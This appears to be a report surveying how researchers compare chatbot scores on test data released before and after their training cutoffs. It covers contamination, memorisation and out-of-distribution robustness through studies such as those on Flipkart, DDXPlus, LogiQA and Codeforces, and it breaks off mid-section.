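# Out-of-distribution evaluation of chatbots with data released before and after the training cutoff

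## Training cutoffs, unfamiliar inputs and the before-and-after comparison

In a before-and-after comparison, researchers score a chatbot on questions that became public before its training data ends and on questions that became public later, then compare the scores. The method relies on the fact that a model cannot have learned from a page that did not exist when its developer collected the data. The difference in scores is harder to interpret, and researchers have disagreed about what it means since the first studies of ChatGPT in 2023.

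### How a chatbot acquires its training data

Developers build a chatbot in stages. They first gather and clean a very large body of text, much of it from the web. In pretraining, a model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in this text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more probable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large group of experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but may respond to a question with three more questions, because lists of questions on the web tend to continue that way.

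Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones so that the model shifts towards what earns rewards. A computer can often mark the outputs in mathematics and programming. Post-training matters for dated tests because it adds data that can be newer than the pretraining text. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* that this training can also look much like an exam.

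Outsiders usually cannot list what a chatbot was trained on. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a seven-page form under the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the length of tens of millions of novels. The company names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It describes the other sources only by kind: academic and patent repositories, government sites, community sites, private datasets from unnamed partners, conversations with ChatGPT users, text generated by earlier OpenAI models, and examples professionals wrote for training. A reader cannot tell from the form whether a particular test question was in the training data.

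Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 only as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, other datasets and synthetic text. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about their models. IBM scored 95 out of 100, but the average was about 41. Training data was among the most opaque topics, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports results on.

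### What a training cutoff is

A model's training cutoff is a date, and its main training data is said to contain little or nothing from after that date. Most developers publish the cutoff, and researchers make do with that. If a model's cutoff is the end of June 2026, a question from May 2026 is a pre-cutoff item and a question from August 2026 is a post-cutoff item. The same question can be post-cutoff for one model and pre-cutoff for its successor.

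Developers do not all mean the same thing by "cutoff". Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models*, a documentation page from 2025, gives two dates for each larger model. The "training data cutoff" is when the data ends, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they were July and January 2025. One likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event for years, so data that ends in July includes only a little of what will be written about June. The two dates can also coincide. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the page for a model released on 1 September 2026, gives June 2026 for both. Anthropic also lists June 2026 for its later Claude Fable 5.2.

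Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, looked for the official training cutoff dates of ten models and found none for Alibaba's four Qwen models, which anyone can download. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but adds that coverage of some domains stops in January 2025. When a cutoff date is missing, researchers usually rely on the release date instead. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, takes each cutoff from the developer's published model description or, if none is given there, infers a cautious one from the release date.

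A published training cutoff is a rough guide. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that it may cover only the pretraining data. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), the developer's date, the date the model gives when asked, and a date estimated from its answers often disagree.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Much of the vocabulary of before-and-after comparisons comes from an older problem in machine learning, which is that a model that does well on data like its training data may do badly on other data. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, give the example of a model that learned to judge reviews of household appliances and then has to judge reviews of hotels. Data that differ from the training data in source, style, subject or period, as the hotel reviews do, are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

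Researchers use the term for three different things. The subject or source may be new, as with the hotels. The style may be new while the subject stays the same, as in an appliance review that is full of misspellings or written in the English of 1750. Or the period may be new, as in a review written next year, in ordinary prose, of a kettle not yet on sale. Before-and-after tests use text from a new period, which may not be new in subject or style. A football report from last Saturday was written after every chatbot's cutoff, yet it closely resembles many older football reports. Text from before the cutoff can also be unfamiliar. A farmer's diary from the 1780s that no one has ever scanned, for example, may differ more from the training data than anything in this week's news.

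The classical theory states the goal exactly. In the version that Wang and colleagues give, the learner looks for the model with the smallest average error over many distributions, including some it had no training data from:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \; \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}^e} \; \ell[f(x), y]$$

Here *f* is a model from the family of possible models *H*, *x* is an input such as a review, and *y* is the right answer. The loss ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from the right one. Each *e* is one setting (appliances, hotels, restaurants) with its own data *D^e*, and *Q* determines how often each setting comes up. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.1 on appliances, 0.3 on hotels and 0.2 on restaurants, and the three come up equally often. The quantity to minimise is then 0.2. But the developer has training data only for appliances,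 so they can directly measure only the 0.1.

This set-up works for a model trained on one tidy dataset but suits a chatbot poorly, partly because nobody outside the company can say which settings the training data included or left out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that finding an OOD dataset for a model like ChatGPT is hard when its training data is unavailable. Publishing the data would not solve the problem, because it covers a large part of the web, which includes reviews of appliances and hotels, reviews with misspellings, and probably some that imitate eighteenth-century English. *OODBench* (2026), which covers models that handle both pictures and text, argues that training on such open-ended material makes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar "ill-defined". How familiar an input is then depends on how many similar texts were in the training data and how similar they were.

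Researchers can make sure that inputs are new to a small model by controlling its training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained one from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which were expected to contain no typing errors, and then added typing errors to the test stories. Outside researchers can't do this with a commercial chatbot, so the practical substitute is to compare its results on data from before and after its training cutoff. Wang and colleagues suggest this when they note that distributions shift across time as well as across domains.

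### Contamination, task contamination and memorisation

The other worry behind before-and-after tests is almost the opposite, that the chatbot is too familiar with the test. Suppose a nursing college publishes an exam of 100 questions on drug doses in March 2024, and a company trains a chatbot on data that runs to the end of that year.

Contamination means that training data contains test questions, their answers or close variants. For example, a student might post a test question with its official answer on a web forum, and a company's crawler might collect the page. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from the milder case in which only the question leaks. Chen and colleagues also count reworded copies as contamination, but they acknowledge that this is disputed because it is hard to tell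 whether a model that answers a reworded question is recalling or reasoning.

Task contamination is the presence in the training data of worked examples of the same task, even if the test questions themselves are absent. Suppose the student never posted anything, but the crawler collected a revision website with four thousand solved dose calculations in the same layout. The chatbot would probably do better on the exam because of them. That doesn't undermine the claim that the chatbot can calculate doses, but it makes the result worthless as evidence that the chatbot can do a task without ever having had examples.

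A chatbot has memorised a test question if it has stored the text or the answer, whereas contamination means only that the question was in its training data. Given the first ten words of question 17, the chatbot produces the rest, followed by the answer, 7.5 ml. If it still answers 7.5 ml when the patient's weight is changed so that the right answer is 9 ml, it is reproducing a stored answer. Memorisation need not be word for word. Ravaut and colleagues describe work on Google's Gemma models that also counts outputs a few edits away from the original. Contamination need not lead to memorisation, since the model may not retain one forum page among trillions of tokens.

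Even full access to the training data does not always separate memorisation from useful practice. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model with public training data, reports the deletion of more than 60,000 training examples that overlapped with a single reading test. It notes that a lower score after such a deletion may mean that the model memorised less or that it lost useful practice. In this report, *exposure* means how much of a test item, or of text about it, appeared in a model's training data.

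### The cutoff gap

The result of a before-and-after comparison is usually a single number, the cutoff gap, which is the accuracy on post-cutoff items minus the accuracy on pre-cutoff items, in percentage points. If a chatbot answers 62% of the old questions correctly and 50% of the new ones, the gap is 50 − 62 = −12 points, where the minus sign indicates a drop. The same drop sounds worse when expressed as a percentage of the old score, about 19%.

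Papers subtract the scores in different orders, so the sign of the difference needs checking. *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test on online discussion threads, subtracts the earlier score from the later one, as this report does. Li and colleagues do the reverse, so their drops are positive.

Four things could contribute to the 12-point gap. Exposure during training may have raised the score on the old questions, but not on the new ones. The new questions may depend on facts the model never learned, such as the name of a minister who took office last month. They may also be harder for reasons unrelated to any model, which is partly why *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next? (2026)* does not treat its own before-and-after difference as a measure of contamination. Finally, the gap may partly reflect chance in which questions the researchers picked. With 200 questions in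 each set, chance alone would produce a gap of about ten points or more, in either direction, in roughly one comparison in twenty.

One can write this as a sum:

gap = lost benefit of exposure + missing facts + difference in difficulty + chance

The invented figures below, all in points, describe three chatbots with the same gap.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost benefit of exposure | −9 | 0 | −1 |
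| Missing facts | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Difference in difficulty | −1 | −3 | −9 |
| Chance | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Cutoff gap | −12 | −12 | −12 |

Three hypothetical chatbots, A, B and C, each score 62% on questions released before their training cutoff and 50% on questions released after it. A's old score was inflated by exposure to the questions during training. B lacks recent information, which newer training data or a search engine could supply. C has very little wrong with it, but its new questions were harder. A researcher who has only the two accuracies cannot tell these cases apart. A gap of zero is just as hard to interpret, because if exposure raised the old score by six points and the new questions are six points easier, the two effects cancel.

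The sum is a way to account for lost points, not an established law. Nobody has shown that its parts operate separately, and often they don't. A question may be hard only for a model that lacks some fact, in which case the same lost points could be counted as either difficulty or missing knowledge. Exposure and knowledge are also hard to separate when the answer is itself a piece of news. A model trained on fifty articles about an election has seen text about the question and has also learned who won. The two are easier to separate for a self-contained logic puzzle, since there is no recent fact to miss.

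Much of the disagreement about these tests is over how to interpret the results. Wang and colleagues treat newly released datasets mainly as a source of unfamiliar inputs, so they take a good score as evidence of robustness. Other researchers take a drop after the cutoff as a sign that the model had memorised the older tests. Others attribute the drop to missing or outdated knowledge, which would make it weak evidence of how well the model reasons. A further group disagrees with both explanations and holds that ability carries over to later material, with little or no drop once the comparison is fair. Some researchers argue that the size of the drop depends on how the questions are written, so the same new documents can produce a large gap or hardly any.

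## The view that newly released datasets test robustness to unfamiliar inputs

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Wang and colleagues tested its robustness, meaning how well it copes with inputs unlike those it learned from. Researchers had usually measured robustness by training a model on one set of texts and testing it on another. The GLUE-X benchmark, for example, used GLUE, a well-known collection of language tasks, as the training set. This method wouldn't work for ChatGPT, because its training data might already have included all of GLUE.

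ChatGPT's training data reportedly ended in 2021, so Wang and colleagues excluded datasets released before 2022 and chose two released that year. The dates make it fairly safe to infer that ChatGPT was not trained on these datasets, but not that the datasets differ from its training data. The case for calling this an out-of-distribution test depends on that difference.

### Product reviews and medical cases

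One dataset came from Flipkart, a large Indian online shop. It holds 205,053 customer reviews of 104 kinds of product, each labelled positive, negative or neutral. To keep the experiment manageable, Wang and colleagues used only the 331 reviews that were between 150 and 160 characters long. The other dataset, DDXPlus, describes about 1.3 million synthetic patients, from which they drew 100 at random. The samples were small partly because OpenAI did not yet let programs send questions to ChatGPT automatically.

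An appendix explains how they built the diagnosis prompts. They translated the French patient records with the dataset's own dictionaries and turned each into a short consultation, which gave the patient's age, sex and first complaint, followed by a doctor's questions and the patient's replies. In the prompt, they told ChatGPT to imagine it was an intern doctor and to choose from a list of 49 diseases, from croup to Ebola, plus "cannot decide". They also required a one-word answer, although many of the disease names are phrases, such as "spontaneous rib fracture". The test was zero-shot, which means the models got instructions but no worked examples or extra training.

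The results are F1 scores, which differ from accuracy. For a single disease, say pneumonia, precision is the share of the model's pneumonia diagnoses that are right, and recall is the share of the real pneumonia patients that it finds. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose ten patients have pneumonia and the model diagnoses pneumonia eight times, six of them correctly. Precision is 75%, recall is 60% and F1 is about 67%. When there are many possible labels, researchers usually average the F1 scores for each label. A DDXPlus score of 20 therefore doesn't mean 20 correct diagnoses out of 100. With about two patients per disease, one answer can greatly change a disease's score.

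The table gives some of the scores that Wang and colleagues report. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Parameters | Flipkart F1 | DDXPlus F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| DeBERTa-L | 435 million | 60.6 | 4.5 |
| Flan-T5-L | 11 billion | 58.3 | 8.4 |
| OPT-66B | 66 billion | 44.5 | 0.3 |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 28.0 | 0.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 175 billion | 57.3 | 19.6 |
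| ChatGPT | 175 billion | 60.6 | 20.2 |

ChatGPT came first on DDXPlus and tied for first on Flipkart. Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT and the models most closely related to it can handle new kinds of data better than the other models, though they stress that the scores are far from perfect.

The evidence that ChatGPT itself was the best model is weak. On the reviews it only matched DeBERTa-L, a model about 400 times smaller. On the DDXPlus diagnoses it beat text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, by 0.6 points, and one changed answer could have reversed that. OpenAI's models did far better on DDXPlus than the other models, none of which scored above 12.3. Wang and colleagues suggest model size and ChatGPT's skill at following conversations as reasons, but neither fits the scores very well. BLOOM is just as large and scored almost zero, while text-davinci-003, which is not a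 chatbot, did nearly as well as ChatGPT.

### What else the scores measured

Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT often didn't answer the medical question in the form the prompt required. It gave informal suggestions and analysis instead of a definite diagnosis, then advised having tests and seeing a doctor. When it had too little information, it said that it could not decide. Wang and colleagues count this as responsible behaviour, and it probably is for a member of the public with chest pain. But every synthetic patient has a recorded disease, so a model gets no credit when it declines to name one. The score of 20.2 therefore depends on how often ChatGPT gave a definite diagnosis as well as how accurately it diagnosed.

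Some of the other low scores probably have little to do with medicine either. OPT-66B and BLOOM did worse than random guessing on DDXPlus, which suggests that much of their output was not a usable answer from the list. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to models that write free text, because DeBERTa-L can only choose among the given labels. They had to clean up some of the free-text answers by hand.

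The Flipkart labels are also unreliable. An appendix prints five reviews with the supposedly correct label and the models' answers. One review begins "worst product dont buy" and describes smoke coming out of the product on first use, but the dataset labels it positive. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 both answered negative and were marked wrong. Another customer writes that the product works fine but arrived in a messy box. The dataset labels this review negative, while both models answered positive. Five examples are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but a model that read every review perfectly would evidently score below 100, perhaps well below. An unknown share of the 40 points ChatGPT missed is therefore due to wrong labels.

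### Whether the inputs were unfamiliar

Wang and colleagues acknowledge more openly than many who later cited them that the datasets might not be OOD for ChatGPT at all, because product reviews and medical diagnosis are common subjects on the internet. They suggest calling the datasets "out-of-example" on the grounds that the particular reviews and patients had not appeared in ChatGPT's training data, and they call for new tests from rarer fields. Even "out-of-example" may be inaccurate for Flipkart, since customers could have posted their reviews on the shop's public site well before anyone compiled them.

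A theorem in their appendix helps to show what is missing. In words, it limits how badly a model can do on new data:

$$\text{error on new data} \le \text{error on training data} + \text{distance} + \lambda^* + \text{sampling allowance}$$

The distance measures how much the new data differs from the training data. λ* is the combined error of the best single model for both kinds of data. The sampling allowance accounts for the limited number of examples and grows with the complexity of the model family. The limit holds with high probability, and a higher probability requires a larger allowance.

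The distance is the important term for an OOD test. If it is close to zero, a good score on the new data shows only that the model does well on familiar material. Outsiders can't calculate the distance without the training data, and a release date doesn't measure it. Wang and colleagues offer the theorem only as an informal aid. They guess that chatbots may do well on new data simply because their error on the training data is so low.

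Proponents of this view reply that, even if ChatGPT has seen many similar reviews and diagnoses, text changes enough over time to make later examples a useful OOD test. This is reasonable for some kinds of writing. Customers in 2022 were reviewing some products that did not exist in 2020, and slang changes. The argument is much less convincing for DDXPlus, because its patients are synthetic and the symptoms of its diseases, which include croup and whooping cough, did not change between 2021 and 2022.

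A researcher could measure how far the reviews had shifted by selecting Flipkart reviews from 2019 in the same way and comparing ChatGPT's scores on the two sets. Wang and colleagues did not do this, and they list a comparison with data from before 2021 as future work. They have only the score from after the cutoff. ChatGPT scored 60.6 on the new reviews, but it might have scored either 75 or 60 on old ones.

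### Two editions of one exam

*GLoRE* (Liu, Teng and colleagues, 2023), a collection of logic tests, provides the missing older data by comparing models on questions from two periods of the Chinese civil service exam. LogiQA 2.0 holds the older questions, in English translation. After ChatGPT's release, the researchers collected 1,354 questions from the 2022 exams and put them into the same format, calling the set LogiQA22. One typical question gives facts about 18 people at a seminar, such as that at least five of the young teachers are women, and four possible conclusions to choose from.

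GPT-4, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021, answered 72.25% of the older questions correctly and 58.49% of the 2022 ones, a cutoff gap of about −14 points. Chance would seldom produce a gap of more than three or four points with sets of this size. Both sets come from the same exam and share a language and format, so this comparison is far better than any possible with Flipkart or DDXPlus alone.

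Liu and colleagues interpret the drop as sensitivity to the data distribution. They reason that a model that had mastered the principles of logic should have done equally well on both exams, since those principles had not changed. They suspect that models rely on superficial features of the questions. They also take the lower score as a sign that GPT-4 had seen little of the newer exam.

RoBERTa, a small older model trained as a baseline on practice questions for each dataset, also fell, from 48.76% to 33.22%, slightly further than GPT-4. It is unlikely to have memorised the older test. Perhaps the 2022 questions were harder, which would explain some of GPT-4's drop too, or perhaps RoBERTa learned patterns from the practice questions that worked only on the older exams. LLaMA and Falcon had smaller gaps, but they scored about 20% on this kind of question, below the 25% expected from guessing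 among four options, so their scores had little room to fall.

A later version of the paper adds newer models, and the drop disappears for the best of them. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in 2025, scored 85.70% on the older questions and 86.30% on those from 2022, so the 2022 exam was not too hard for a language model. But by 2025 the 2022 questions had been public for some time and may have predated the model's training cutoff. The nearly equal scores could mean either that QwQ-32B reasons better than GPT-4 did or that its training data included both exams.

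### Changing the style instead of the date

Evaluators can also make inputs less familiar by rewriting old ones, without relying on dates. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform for testing the safety of language models, uses a set of rewritten film reviews. The set dates from 2023, when its creators tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on it. They rewrote 872 sentences from a standard collection of reviews, adding typing errors, substituting Shakespearean words ("doth" for "do"), or imitating the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible and Romantic poetry. The model has to judge whether each sentence is positive or negative, and the rewriting should not change the right answer.

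Here each new input is matched to the older sentence it was made from, a control that the Flipkart test lacked. On the original sentences, GPT-3.5 was right 88.65% of the time and GPT-4 94.38%. Typing errors made little difference to either. Rewriting whole sentences lowered accuracy more, especially in the rarer styles. The table shows accuracy in 2023 beside the scores Deniz and colleagues obtained two years later. It covers the looser rewrites, in which the paraphrasing program sometimes picked a less probable word to make the style stronger.

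| Model and year of test | Tweet | Shakespearean | Biblical | Romantic poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 81.0% | 64.6% | 63.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 90.6% | 83.1% | 83.1% | 85.8% |
| ChatGPT-4o (2025) | 89.6% | 82.3% | 81.3% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 90.8% | 84.5% | 83.6% | 87.4% |
| Grok 3 (2025) | 90.8% | 85.2% | 83.5% | 86.9% |

GPT-4 was far less sensitive to style than GPT-3.5, but progress seems to stop after that. Models improved so much at other tasks between 2023 and 2025 that they probably learned more about Biblical English too. Scores more likely stopped improving because some of the rewrites change what the review means, which limits how high a model can score. Deniz and colleagues print the versions of one sentence that calls a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". One Biblical version adds a remark about the lace of a skirt, and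 one Shakespearean version calls the film "a soberly sad look". A model that labels the Shakespearean version negative has arguably read it correctly, but it is marked wrong, much as ChatGPT was on the smoking kitchen appliance.

Some very low scores are suspicious for a different reason. A small model that its developers had trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, got only 14% right across all the styles. Deniz and colleagues attribute this to the training method. But random guessing between positive and negative would get about 50% right, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. That is a failure to follow instructions rather than to understand unusual English.

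The 2023 researchers also varied the demonstrations, which are worked examples in the prompt. They gave the models eight film reviews with the right answers, written either in ordinary English or in the same style as the test. On Shakespearean sentences, GPT-3.5 scored 64.6% with no examples, 67.7% with ordinary ones and 74.2% with Shakespearean ones. GPT-4 scored 83.1%, 86.8% and 87.7%, so ordinary examples helped it almost as much as Shakespearean ones.

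Examples from the wrong subject could do harm. In a further test the models answered multiple-choice questions about the news of 2020, which their training data covered, after five worked examples. With examples about machine learning, GPT-3.5 fell from 73.5% to 63.6% and GPT-4 from 77.4% to 74.7%. General-knowledge examples raised GPT-4 to 85.1% but still lowered GPT-3.5's score. No new facts or later dates were involved. The models lost these points because of a mismatch between the question and the text just before it, which is a kind of unfamiliarity that a before-and-after comparison doesn't pick up. (The same researchers also used news from 2023, but that tests knowledge more than style.)

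### Later uses of the 2022 datasets

Flipkart and DDXPlus stayed in use after their release dates could no longer show that they were new to the models being tested. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, used both as OOD tests for two Llama 2 models and Mixtral 8x7B. Both datasets were public before these models came out, so the models may have seen them in training. Yang and colleagues simply assume that the datasets are out-of-distribution. They describe product reviews as probably underrepresented in training data, whereas Wang and colleagues had conceded that such reviews are all over the internet.

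When Mixtral did well on the Flipkart reviews, the researchers began to doubt their assumption that the data was unfamiliar and suggested that the reviews might be less OOD for Mixtral than for Llama 2. That may be true, but the reasoning is circular. If a poor score is taken to show a lack of robustness and a good score to show that the data was familiar, no result could show that a model is robust. To avoid this, researchers have to establish how unfamiliar the inputs are before looking at the scores, which outsiders can't do for a commercial chatbot.

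Yang and colleagues also show how much accuracy depends on the prompt. Mixtral diagnosed 37% of the 100 DDXPlus patients correctly with a plain prompt. It diagnosed 60% of the same patients correctly when a series of prompts had it find and clean up unfamiliar wording before answering, and then check its answer.

By 2025 researchers were mostly using DDXPlus as an ordinary medical benchmark, without claiming that it was new to the models. In *H-DDx*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 22 models the symptoms and history of 730 DDXPlus patients and asked each model for five possible diagnoses in its own words. Claude Sonnet 4 included the true disease in 83.9% of cases, GPT-4o in 80.4% and GPT-5 in 78.3%, all without extended reasoning. They object that this kind of scoring treats every wrong answer alike, even though mistaking influenza for another respiratory infection is a much less serious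 error than mistaking it for migraine. When they gave credit for near misses, a small medical model called MediPhi rose from 20th place to 2nd.

*Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) reports still higher scores, with a diagnostic accuracy on DDXPlus of 91.55% for GPT-4o and 94.57% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 66.80% when it also had to decide which examinations to order.

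Chatbots have certainly improved since ChatGPT scored 20.2 in 2023, but comparing that score with these figures doesn't show that they have become robust to unfamiliar medical cases. The 2023 figure is an F1 score from 100 patients, obtained with a confusing instruction and no credit for caution, while the later ones are accuracies from other samples and prompts. DDXPlus had also been public for about three years by the time of the later tests, long enough for its patients, or discussions of them, to enter the training data. The scores alone can't separate the effects of better models, different test conditions and possible exposure to the data.

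The more recent medical studies mostly examine how a model reaches its diagnosis rather than whether the cases are unfamiliar. For *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), five medical reviewers examined 130 combinations of facts that had strongly affected models' diagnoses of DDXPlus patients. They judged 111 medically valid and 11 invalid or a kind of shortcut. The invalid ones clustered around symptoms the patient did not have. *KlinikeBench* (2026) has 333 clinical tasks of its own and checks whether a model asks the necessary questions and takes the required actions, as well as whether it names the right disease. Claude Opus 5 named the right disease in 90.7% of the tasks but met the full standard in only 29.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 87.4% and 24.3%.

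## The view that a drop after the cutoff shows memorised tests

Many researchers suspect that a chatbot's score on datasets released before its training cutoff is too high, because its training data included the questions or worked examples of the same task. On this view, the score on datasets released after the cutoff is closer to the model's real ability, and the gap between the two scores roughly measures how many points the exposure added. Researchers who treat new datasets as a test of robustness are mainly interested in the later score.

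A drop after the cutoff can't by itself show that a model memorised the tests, since the newer questions may just be harder. The case is much stronger if the drop comes at each model's own cutoff, if a model does best on the questions that probably appeared most often in its training data, and if models can reproduce answers that weren't in the prompt. Researchers have found some evidence of all three. Most of it comes from programming, where thousands of dated problems are available and a computer can mark the answers.

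### Old and new classification tasks

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) compared 12 models on 16 datasets. Five of the models were OpenAI's, from the original GPT-3 of 2020 to GPT-3.5-turbo of March 2023, and seven were open models such as Meta's LLaMA. The task in each dataset is to put a text into one of a few classes. Nine of the datasets date from 2009 to 2019 and come from the standard collections GLUE and SuperGLUE. The other seven came out between 2021 and 2023 and cover less familiar subjects, such as legal wills and metaphors in headlines.

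Li and Flanigan checked whether each of 12 models beat the majority baseline on each of 16 datasets. The majority baseline is the accuracy of a program that ignores the text and always gives the most common label. Of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, 136 had a dataset released before the model's training cutoff and 56 had one released after it. They used this check instead of averaging accuracies because a few datasets with very large differences could have dominated an average.

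Models beat the baseline far more often on pre-cutoff datasets than on later ones, both with and without worked examples in the prompt, and the difference is much too large to be due to chance. The table shows this pattern for GPT-3.5-turbo, with its accuracy without worked examples on three of the older datasets and on all four released after its September 2021 cutoff.

| Dataset | Year | Majority baseline | GPT-3.5-turbo |
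|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2009 | 52.7% | 72.6% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 2018 | 50.5% | 85.1% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 2019 | 62.2% | 87.1% |
| NLI4Wills (statements in legal wills) | 2022 | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| CREPE (questions with false assumptions) | 2023 | 72.8% | 69.3% |
| NewsMet (metaphors in headlines) | 2023 | 52.3% | 51.1% |
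| FOMC (statements on interest rates) | 2023 | 49.4% | 59.5% |

Li and Flanigan tried to rule out the possibility that the newer tasks were harder. They excluded tasks known to be difficult for language models, such as school mathematics. They also looked at the scores of models fine-tuned for each task, that is, trained on examples from that task's dataset. These scores were unrelated to the year of release (R² = 0.001, so the year accounts for about a thousandth of the variation).

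This check is useful, but it measures a slightly different kind of difficulty. A fine-tuned model can learn what the labels mean from many examples, while a chatbot given no examples has to work out from a line or two of instructions what counts as, say, a supported statement in a will. A new task could therefore be as easy to learn as an old one but harder to explain in a prompt.

The pattern also held when Li and Flanigan looked at each model separately, although the models' cutoffs ranged from 2019 to 2022. This suggests that performance depends on whether a dataset is older than the model's training data, rather than on the dataset's age alone. They also found that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did better than its predecessor on datasets from before 2021 but worse on later ones. A general improvement in following instructions should have helped with both.

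### Signs of worked examples in the training data

Li and Flanigan also searched for worked examples in the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA that researchers had trained further on small public datasets. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna beat LLaMA by 10.6 points on RTE, which tests this skill. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of judging whether a text is positive or negative, and Alpaca beat LLaMA by 14.6 points on that task. But Alpaca also gained 24.2 points on CREPE, for which the search found no examples, so a gain does not prove that a model has seen examples of the task.

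For the other models, Li and Flanigan tried extraction, asking a model to produce training examples for a named task. GPT-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003 could do this for all nine of the older tasks. This evidence is weak because they counted any suitable example, whether or not it matched a real one, and a capable model can invent a plausible example once it knows what the task is.

A stricter test used Spider, a dataset in which the model turns a question into a database query. Li and Flanigan withheld the layout of the database and counted how often the model still produced the exact query stored in the dataset, including the names of tables and columns it had not been shown. Later GPT models did so more often, and models with more exact matches had higher accuracy on Spider (a correlation of 0.88). However, more capable models could do better on both measures, and Li and Flanigan acknowledge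 that they can't say how much of the improvement came from contamination.

FOMC is an exception among the new datasets. It is named after the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, and the model must classify sentences as hawkish (in favour of higher rates), dovish or neutral. The dataset came out in 2023, well after the cutoffs of all the GPT models in the study, yet three of them beat the baseline and could produce examples of the task. Li and Flanigan note that its creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before publishing it. They suggest that OpenAI may have trained later versions on the data sent in those tests, in which case evaluating a model can leak a dataset to the model's developer.

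This is only a conjecture, and it fits the earliest of the three models badly. OpenAI released text-davinci-002, which scored 61.5% on FOMC, in January 2022, so it would probably have needed a later update to learn from experiments for a 2023 paper. The models may also have done well because newspapers have written about hawks and doves at central banks for decades.

Li and Flanigan removed five of the 56 post-cutoff pairs because the model could produce examples of the task, which left 51 that looked uncontaminated. Among these, only text-davinci-001 beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, on a set of sentences from political news. On a quick reading, this seems to show that the models of the time could do almost no tasks they had not seen in training.

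But most of the 51 pairs involve weak models. The five pairs that Li and Flanigan removed all belonged to the three most capable GPT models, which leaves only seven pairs from those three. The open models had 6 or 7 billion parameters, and several rarely gave a usable label. Without worked examples, LLaMA got 2.2% right on one news dataset, where the majority baseline is 50.7%. With a few examples in the prompt, it got 48.3%, so its main difficulty was evidently giving the answer in the right form.

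The result of 1 in 51 is therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots, which can easily answer in the requested form. The concern about task contamination is more relevant to them. Developers now deliberately train chatbots on large collections of worked examples, so even a dataset that is certainly new may contain a kind of task the model was trained on many times.

### Programming problems as a natural experiment

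Datasets from different years differ in many ways besides their dates. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, reduced these differences by using two websites that have each published the same kind of problem for years. Codeforces has programming contest problems going back to 2010, and Project Euler has published mathematical puzzles since 2001, usually with a single number as the answer. There were already suspicions that models had been trained on problems from both sites. In March 2023, the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

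Researchers could measure the effect of exposure directly by training a model on a random half of the problems and testing it on both halves, or by planting test questions in its training data. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that with GPT-4. But its training cutoff of September 2021 created what economists call a natural experiment, because it divided the problems into those that were probably in its training data and those that probably were not, for reasons unrelated to the problems.

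Roberts and colleagues also needed to know which of the old problems appeared most often in the model's training data. Programmers often post their solutions on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so the researchers searched it for each problem's title and number and counted the mentions. They call this count GitHub presence. It is only a rough measure of exposure, but a problem that hundreds of people have written about is more likely to be in the training data than one nobody has written about.

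They then had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo write a program for each of about 8,100 Codeforces problems, 1,378 of them from after the cutoff, and ran the programs on the site's test cases. For the 837 Project Euler problems they asked for the answer alone. Finally, they fitted a regression, which estimates how the chance of success depends on difficulty and GitHub presence and whether this changes at the cutoff. In symbols:

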